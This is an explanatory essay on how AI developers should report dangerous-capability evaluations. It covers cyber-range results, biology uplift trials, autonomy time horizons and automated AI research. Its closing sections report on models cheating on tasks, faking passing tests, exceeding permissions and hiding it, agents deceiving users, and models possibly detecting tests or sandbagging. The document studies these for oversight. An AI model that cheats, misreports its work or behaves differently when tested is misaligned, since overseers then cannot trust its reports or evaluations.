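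The safeguards also differ between customers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cyber requests, but offers approved security users a version that refuses less and is still monitored. The AISI result is a better guide to what approved users could do than to what ordinary customers could. A usable report would therefore describe the safeguards for each group with access.

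The missing security team is harder to allow for, because AISI's test could not show whether the model would have avoided detection or kept its access after being detected. How much that matters depends on the victim. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two organizations that run critical infrastructure and gained extensive control of both networks. One organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other's noticed nothing. For an organization like the second, a test without defenders may be fairly realistic.

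### The head start and the simulated network

The setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can turn a foothold into control of a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get the foothold. The result is still serious, because a real attacker can often get a foothold with a stolen password or a deceptive email. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version of the test.

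Other features of the network made the result less representative. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. A larger network would have had more ways in but also more for an attacker to search through, so it is not obvious whether it would have been harder to attack.

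The result still matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the range to hold for much longer. But a reader who doesn't know about the head start and the missing updates might think the question was settled and not ask for the right follow-up test.

### Counting runs and costs

A success rate means little without the number of runs. Two successes in two runs and 12 in 12 are both 100%, but 12 in 12 is stronger evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeds 22% of the time would succeed twice in a row about one time in 20. To succeed 12 times in a row that often, it would need a success rate of about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are therefore strong evidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%, while two in two would only have been strong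 evidence of a rate above about 22%.

The phrase "every completed run" also needs checking. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate only to 92%, so excluding it hardly matters here. But a company that wanted a low score could stop slow runs early and count them as failures, and one selling a security product could exclude them as incomplete. A report should give the number of runs started and the reason for excluding any of them.

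The best run can also mislead. Several headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. An attacker can't know in advance which run will be fastest, so to have a good chance of matching that time, they might have to start 12 runs at once, which would cost roughly 12 × $168, or $2,000. That is still cheap, but 40 times the figure in the headlines.

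A report also has to give cost and success rate together. If each run cost $168 but only three in ten succeeded, an attacker would spend about $560 per success. These figures cover only the use of the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of getting an initial foothold.

### Failures need more explanation than successes

A model that succeeds at a task with poor tools and a small budget can do the task, but one that fails under those conditions might have succeeded with better elicitation. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A company that reports a failure should therefore describe the tools and instructions it gave the model, the limits it set on time and tokens, and whether the model was still making progress when it reached them.

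AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview shows why developers should report the average number of steps completed and the token limit as well as the success rate. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, the model took over the network in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected better results with a higher limit. If a lower limit had stopped all ten attempts, a report of "0 out of 10" would have looked reassuring, but the average number of steps would have shown how close the model was to succeeding.

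Mythos Preview also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure isn't evidence that it would be bad at attacking such equipment. For this reason, a report should include where a failed run stopped.

### Setting the April and December results side by side

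| | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Security of the network | Weak | Hardened, with automated protection |
| Planted route | Yes | No |
| Security team | None | None |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Tokens | Limit of 100 million per run | Median of 73.1 million used |

In eight months, the best published result went from occasional success against a weak network to consistent success against a much stronger one. This is a rapid advance even after allowing for the head start. However, the two models can't be compared directly, because their results come from different ranges and AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. Comparing models on Zero Energy alone is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run on that range, which its two successors solved.

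AISI's April post also omits the cost in dollars and whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, both of which the December post included. Readers therefore can't tell whether an attack became cheaper between the two tests, or whether refusals limited Mythos Preview's performance.

The model's name is not enough to identify it either, because different versions can share a name. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least that much better about one time in five. The successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Whether or not the improvement is real, a company that tests one version and releases another should report both versions and what changed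 between them.

A company can't skip these tests just because it never trained its model to hack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks models increasingly gain cyber-attack skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently.

### From a test result to a rating

A company should also report its own threshold and whether it thinks the model has reached it. OpenAI calls the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

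Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, meaning that the evidence was not good enough to show the model was below the threshold. Its November system card stated that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level, meaning that the evidence showed it was above the threshold. A cautious company may take the same precautions in both cases, but readers need to know which conclusion applies, because further testing could reverse the first and is much less likely to reverse the second.

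AISI thought its results supported the rating, and the test fits the second way of reaching it quite well. The models had only a goal and no planted route, and they did original research. The fit is weaker for the word "complete", because the setup error spared the models part of the attack, and for "hardened", because some protections were missing. The test provides less evidence for the first way because the network was a simulation. Irregular's tests are more relevant to the first way because they used real software. GPT-6 Astra failed all the Elite challenges in those tests, which suggests that it had not clearly met that standard.

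OpenAI's definition is more specific than a promise to act on "significant" risk, but it doesn't set a passing score. Two companies could see the same 12 successes and disagree about whether the target was hardened. A better threshold would specify the test and passing score in advance, such as success in at least half of 20 runs on a range with current security updates and an active security team.

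AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Similarly, the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out attacks that a human directs. A company could therefore test only what its model does alone and still have a good case that it has met its legal duty, even though criminals working with the model may achieve more than the model does alone.

### What to hold back until a repair

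A company can publish almost everything in the first table on the day of release, because an attacker learns very little from the number of runs, the success rate or the cost. The sensitive material is the details of unpatched flaws, working attack code, and full records of successful runs, which may contain both. Readers can judge the model without most of it. Anthropic's policy proposal would let a company redact such details if it says what kind of information it removed.

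The design of the test network is also sensitive because later models may learn it in training if a map or solution appears on the web. A high score would then measure memory as well as skill, and the testers would have to build a new range, which took AISI five months for Zero Energy. Testers can publicly describe the kind of company the range simulates, its protections and the goal, and keep the map and solutions private until they retire the range.

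Security researchers already delay publishing flaws through a practice called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. The maintainers use that time to prepare a fix. Once it is available, both sides can publish what they know. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maintainers a reason to act.

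A company can write its capability report the same way. At release, it might state that its model found 14 serious flaws in widely used software and that the maintainers have repaired 11. As each repair came out, the company would name the program and describe the flaw. Readers would learn straight away how capable the model was, and outside experts could check the claims later.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how such a delay can fail. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws and reported them to the maintainers, who released emergency repairs on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than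 the repairs, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

In a capability report, even the name of the affected software can be sensitive. PHP's code is public, so anyone who hears that it contains a critical flaw can use a capable model to look for it. Until the flaws are fixed, reporting that "our model found two critical flaws in PHP" could be dangerous. Replacing "PHP" with "widely used software" gives an attacker little to go on and still tells the reader nearly as much about the model.

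The danger continues after the fix comes out, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and many website owners take days or weeks to install an update. It would be safer for a company to name the software when the fix comes out but publish the details only after most users have installed it. The company may never need to publish the working attack, since an independent evaluator can confirm privately that it works.

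AI makes it harder to decide how long the delay should be. Maintainers who receive hundreds of reports at once need more time to repair the flaws, but attackers with similar models may find the same flaws sooner, which is a reason to shorten the delay. Whatever its length, the company should publish the date the delay will end. Otherwise it could use an unrepaired flaw as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely.

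## What to report about biological weapons capability

Nobody can test a model's help with biological weapons as directly as AISI tested its ability to hack, because that would mean seeing whether people using the model could make and release a weapon. Companies use substitutes, from written questions to laboratory work on safer tasks, and each leaves out part of the real problem. A report is useful if readers can tell from it what each test leaves out.

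### Knowledge tests, red-teaming and planning exercises

The easiest substitute to run is a knowledge test, a set of biology questions that software can mark. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). Low scores on these tests used to be reassuring, because a model can't teach a subject it doesn't know. High scores are harder to interpret, because knowing the answer is only part of doing the work. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's definition of "high risk", and who wasn't sure OpenAI could tell either.

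In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the scale its experts used to rate uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other resources. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 means it offered insights that few experts in the world could. The biology experts' median score was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With so few raters, readers need the individual scores as well as the median.

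Red-teaming can reveal faults that a quiz would miss. Anthropic's reviewers found figures the model had guessed and errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others kept working from them. An expert's rating may therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice.

In a planning exercise, teams write a complete plan, and graders mark it without anyone carrying it out. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists in other fields. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. But Anthropic does not describe any team that worked without it, so the participants' impressions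 are the only evidence of what it added.

### Trials with a comparison group

A controlled trial measures that difference by comparing the results of novices who work with a model and novices who work without it. The group without the model should have internet access, because a misuser would have it too and because the state laws exclude risks from information already publicly accessible.

Two trials from February 2026 are especially informative, and both used models from around mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

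| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Eight sets of biology questions and computing problems | Laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Comparison | Internet only; 10 people alternated between conditions and 47 worked in just one | 77 with models and the internet, 76 with the internet only, assigned at random |
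| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Misuse filters | On | Off |
| Result without a model | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Result with a model | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Ratio, with 95% confidence interval | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' interval lies entirely above 1, so their result is unlikely to be due to luck alone. However, "4.16 times more accurate" seems to be a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by wrong ones). Going from 5% to just over 17% means about three and a half times as many correct answers. The gap between the two kinds of ratio grows when success is common. A rise from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds but multiplies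 the success rate by only 1.6, so a report should always give both underlying rates.

The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts. On one set of tasks, everyone received the key scientific paper and the advantage disappeared, which suggests that the models helped partly by finding the right source. The models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so uplift could grow as people learn to use the same models better.

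Four people with models and five without them finished the core tasks in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had registered this measure before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These precautions make it hard to choose a flattering result afterwards or to mark one group more generously. But far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for, since they had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

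On partial progress, by contrast, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated effect on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. It still suggests that an average effect much above 2.6 times was unlikely with the models of the time.

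According to METR's account, written by one of the trial's co-authors, the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, complicates this explanation. Under the original coding of one task, 56 people in the model group chose the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, not 21%.

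Those 29 may also have been the more careful workers, so 41% probably overstates what the others would have achieved with correct advice. Still, wrong advice from the models clearly held some people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but may understate how much current models help. A company that cites it in a new system card should state which models the participants used.

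Trials are also slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and METR notes that four frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes large trials about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker tests for every release in between. This works only if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result, which it cannot do once a model's weights are public.

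### An invented trial of 40 novices

Suppose a company recruits 40 novices and gives half of them its model. Four of the 20 without the model complete a laboratory task (20%), compared with seven of the 20 with it (35%). The company could truthfully announce either that its model raised the success rate by 75% or that it found no statistically significant uplift.

An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is:

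(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here that gives 0.15 ± 0.27, or from −12 to +42 percentage points. The model might lower the success rate, leave it unchanged, or roughly triple it, from 20% to 62%. If the company's safety framework treated a gain of 25 points as dangerous, this trial could not show whether the model exceeded that threshold.

With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about +6 to +24 points. The company could then conclude that the model helps, but probably by less than 25 points.

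A reader can do this calculation from the size of each group and the number of people in it who succeeded. As with the cyber tests, percentages alone aren't enough. The report also needs to account for people who dropped out. If five of the 20 people with the model had left early and the company had left them out of the count, the group's success rate would have risen from 35% to 47%.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the statistical significance of the result on one task depended on which participants were analyzed. When dropouts counted as failures, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Because Hong and colleagues reported both analyses and had registered their main measure in advance,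 readers can see that this was one favorable result among several. A company that published only the second analysis could make the same trial look like clear evidence of uplift.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

System cards often leave out facts like these. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

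- **Relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what score would raise or settle the worry, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction:** the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the model's best performance.
- **Performance:** average and best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty.
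- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, who they were, and how their conditions differed from the model's.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, so a clear description of a poor test could get full marks. The first version's criteria also cover only knowledge tests and similar benchmarks, which are the weakest kind of evidence, while an appendix gives preliminary guidance on human trials.

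In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, which leaves 23 to compare. Eight of these were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one card but fully met by none. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have disproved the company's conclusion.

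Individual cards did worse than this combined total. On its best-reported test, the Gemini card at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 11 of 20 for o3. Reed and Righetti also worked on other parts of this evidence (both helped write STREAM, and Righetti co-wrote the laboratory trial), so a comparison by a separate group would be useful. However, they showed each company their assessment and invited objections.

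Omissions in developers' reports could change a reader's conclusion about a model's capability. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. But it used a version with only one correct answer per question, which probably no longer distinguished between the two models. On a harder version, where the model had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

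### Details that could help a misuser

Suppose a company reported that its model gives sound advice on four stages of making a weapon and poor advice on the fifth. Governments would want to know this, but someone planning to misuse the model would learn which answers to trust and where to look for other help. Delaying publication wouldn't make this information safe, as it often does with a software flaw, because nobody can patch a biological method.

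Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models, as with a cyber range, and people could look up the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their participants had come across questions from two public tests online, and they stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Rodriguez and colleagues included the correct answer to the materials problem in their article. This did little harm because the problem is a training exercise, but future testers can no longer assume that a model solved it without having seen the answer.

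Even a general finding carries some risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reporting how much models can raise novices' scores might attract people who had not considered misusing the models. They published anyway, without operational details, because hiding the result would have left governments less prepared. Hong and colleagues asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publication, and the board approved it. Two of the trial's funders had seats on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies.

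The usual claim that companies can safely publish a test's design, human baselines and overall scores is mostly right. Group sizes, experts' average scores and the widths of confidence intervals don't help anyone grow or release a pathogen. An overall score might help a misuser pick a model, but most would probably try the strongest available one anyway. Safeguard scores are more sensitive, because a misuser could use a ranking to find the model whose safeguards are easiest to bypass. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of the people using models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, but they combined results across models, so the figure doesn't identify the one with the weakest safeguards.

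The harder problem is that an overall score can hide the most important result. Judging by completion rates alone, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't seem to help, and the advantage appears only in the separate steps. They could name those steps because the tasks were stand-ins. With a test closer to a real weapon, a company could report that novices with the model did better at 21 of 22 stages without naming the stages. An expert reader then couldn't tell whether the remaining stage was minor or the one that stops nearly everybody.

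Someone outside the company therefore has to see the details. Under STREAM, a company that leaves sensitive information out of its system card gives it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the card. The statement is much more useful if it specifies what the body saw and whether the body agrees with the company's conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models before release, has published some of its assessments separately from the developers, which makes it harder for a company to quote only the favorable parts. In some cases an outsider could also run a secret test inside secure hardware.

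Companies can also publish more of their test questions than they usually do. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends publishing one example question from each test, with dangerous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. A redacted example would have helped clarify this, and the other 32 questions could have stayed secret.

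### Deciding without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) listed a small trial on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming and knowledge tests as evidence. In July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

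Acting before there is proof makes sense when a trial takes longer than the time between releases and a mistake could kill many people. But a company may say "we cannot rule it out" because its test was weak as well as because its model is capable. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and even the invented trial of 40 people could not exclude a tripling of the success rate. A company that makes this announcement should therefore report the interval from its tests and the effect size it would consider dangerous, so that readers can see whether a larger trial might change the decision.

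The precaution also leads to less disclosure. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. It also plans to drop one of its three automated tests for help with known weapons. This saves effort, but it leaves the public with less evidence about capability just as the models improve. Since more then depends on the safeguards, the report should include more evidence about them.

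Changes to the safeguards need the same explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic loosened the filters in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests, and that Fable 5 then blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. It still blocked work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology. The 85% figure measures how much less often customers run into the filters. To judge the effect on safety, readers would also need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

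Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as meeting CB-1, though it says it is hard to be sure.

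CB-2 is now the harder threshold to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among that year's changes to its safety framework. When a company changes a threshold, it should also report whether the new model would have crossed the old one, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from the model or the new threshold.

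Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from the latest planning exercise. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work on one scenario without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what score would have changed it. The cards that Reed and colleagues examined had the same gap a year and a half earlier. Before the next exercise, Anthropic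 could close this gap by publishing the feasibility score at which it would treat CB-2 as crossed.

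## What to report about long-range autonomy and internal use

Some models can act for long periods without human direction. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls this long-range autonomy and defines it as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause a serious harm, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing the model. The definition includes deceiving people when the plan requires it.

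Long-range autonomy is a property of general-purpose models, and most of its uses are ordinary, such as debugging code for three days. Autonomous weapons are a different subject. They are drones and other arms that choose and attack targets without a human decision, and the debate about them mostly concerns the laws of war.

Autonomy makes the other dangers worse. If a model can break into networks but needs new instructions every ten minutes, its users' time limits how many networks it can attack. If it can work alone for a day, one person can start hundreds of attacks in a morning. OpenAI adds that a model skilled at both hacking and working alone might get past the company's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk.

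The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk directly covers harmful autonomy, since it includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The definition lists evading the control of a developer or user separately. A model can work alone for four days without evading control if it does exactly what its user wanted, but ignoring an order to stop is evasion even in the first minute. Autonomy still largely determines how much harm a model could do after evading control, so a company has to measure autonomy to assess the risk of evasion.

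OpenAI made long-range autonomy a "Research Category", which it promises to study, rather than a "Tracked Category", which it must measure before each major release. It thought the ways autonomy could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disagreed because autonomy was already improving quickly. The category does have one practical effect, which is that once a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked danger, OpenAI's framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The wording of that commitment later led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its regulatory duties, does list loss of control alongside cyber offense and weapons.

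### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR measures how long skilled people take on each task, or estimates it if nobody has finished. The model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) described a set of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.

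The last step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is 50%. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 16 hours and b = 0.6 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 3.2 hours and 20% of those that take 80 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without review. A company should report both the 50% and 80% horizons.

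The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. A model with a 27-hour horizon might take 40 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours.

That is also the highest figure so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because the newest models could already do nearly all the old ones, as METR (2026) had acknowledged in January, and it is hard to fit a curve with so few failures.

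Models did worse at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days. This is only partly reassuring, because many harmful tasks, such as breaking into a network, also have checkable results.

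The exact horizon is uncertain. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A safety framework that sets a threshold at, say, 40 hours should therefore specify whether the central estimate or the top of the interval must reach it.

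### Automated AI research

Because automated AI research could speed up every other danger, Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for it, but they measure different things.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due in large part to automation.

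METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may be close to meeting the second of these conditions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, both because it ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times and because Anthropic's definition requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much. Readers can't settle the question themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

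A company can make AI's effect on research look larger or smaller by choosing what to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview, twice the gain METR later estimated in the pace of progress. Both figures could be right, since progress also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. A company reporting on automated research should therefore state whether it measured the work of individuals or the progress of models, which earlier period it used as a baseline, and how much of the change it attributes to AI.

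### How often models cheat

A company needs to report on both a model's capabilities and its tendency to break instructions, because the two are separate. A very capable model may follow its instructions reliably, and a weak one may break them constantly without doing much harm.

Testers measure one bad tendency by counting how often a model cheats. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. Another AI system reads the full record of each run and looks for violations, but it misses some, so the measured rates are minimums. All five models that AISI tested cheated without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models called their own cheating wrong less than half the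 time, so asking a model whether it followed the rules is a poor check.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when a company runs a model many times. A model that cheats in 1% of runs would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. Most cheating is probably minor, such as faking a passing result on a software test. A report should separate those cases from ones in which the model exceeded its permissions or hid what it had done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* makes a similar distinction. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of those involved both going beyond the task and deception. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

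Cheating also distorts measures of capability. Metavert reports that at least 16% of apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Counting them would overstate a model's time horizon, but a company that removed them would have to explain how it decided which successes were illegitimate.

### Good behavior in tests

If a model can recognize a test, its results may not show how it behaves when nobody is watching. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model might behave well only when a situation looks like a test, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

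Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would make it misbehave in one of every 20 real runs. The model then behaves well in all 100 staged tests. If it can't tell tests from real work, a faulty model would have a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of passing them all, so the tester can lower the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to less than 0.1%.

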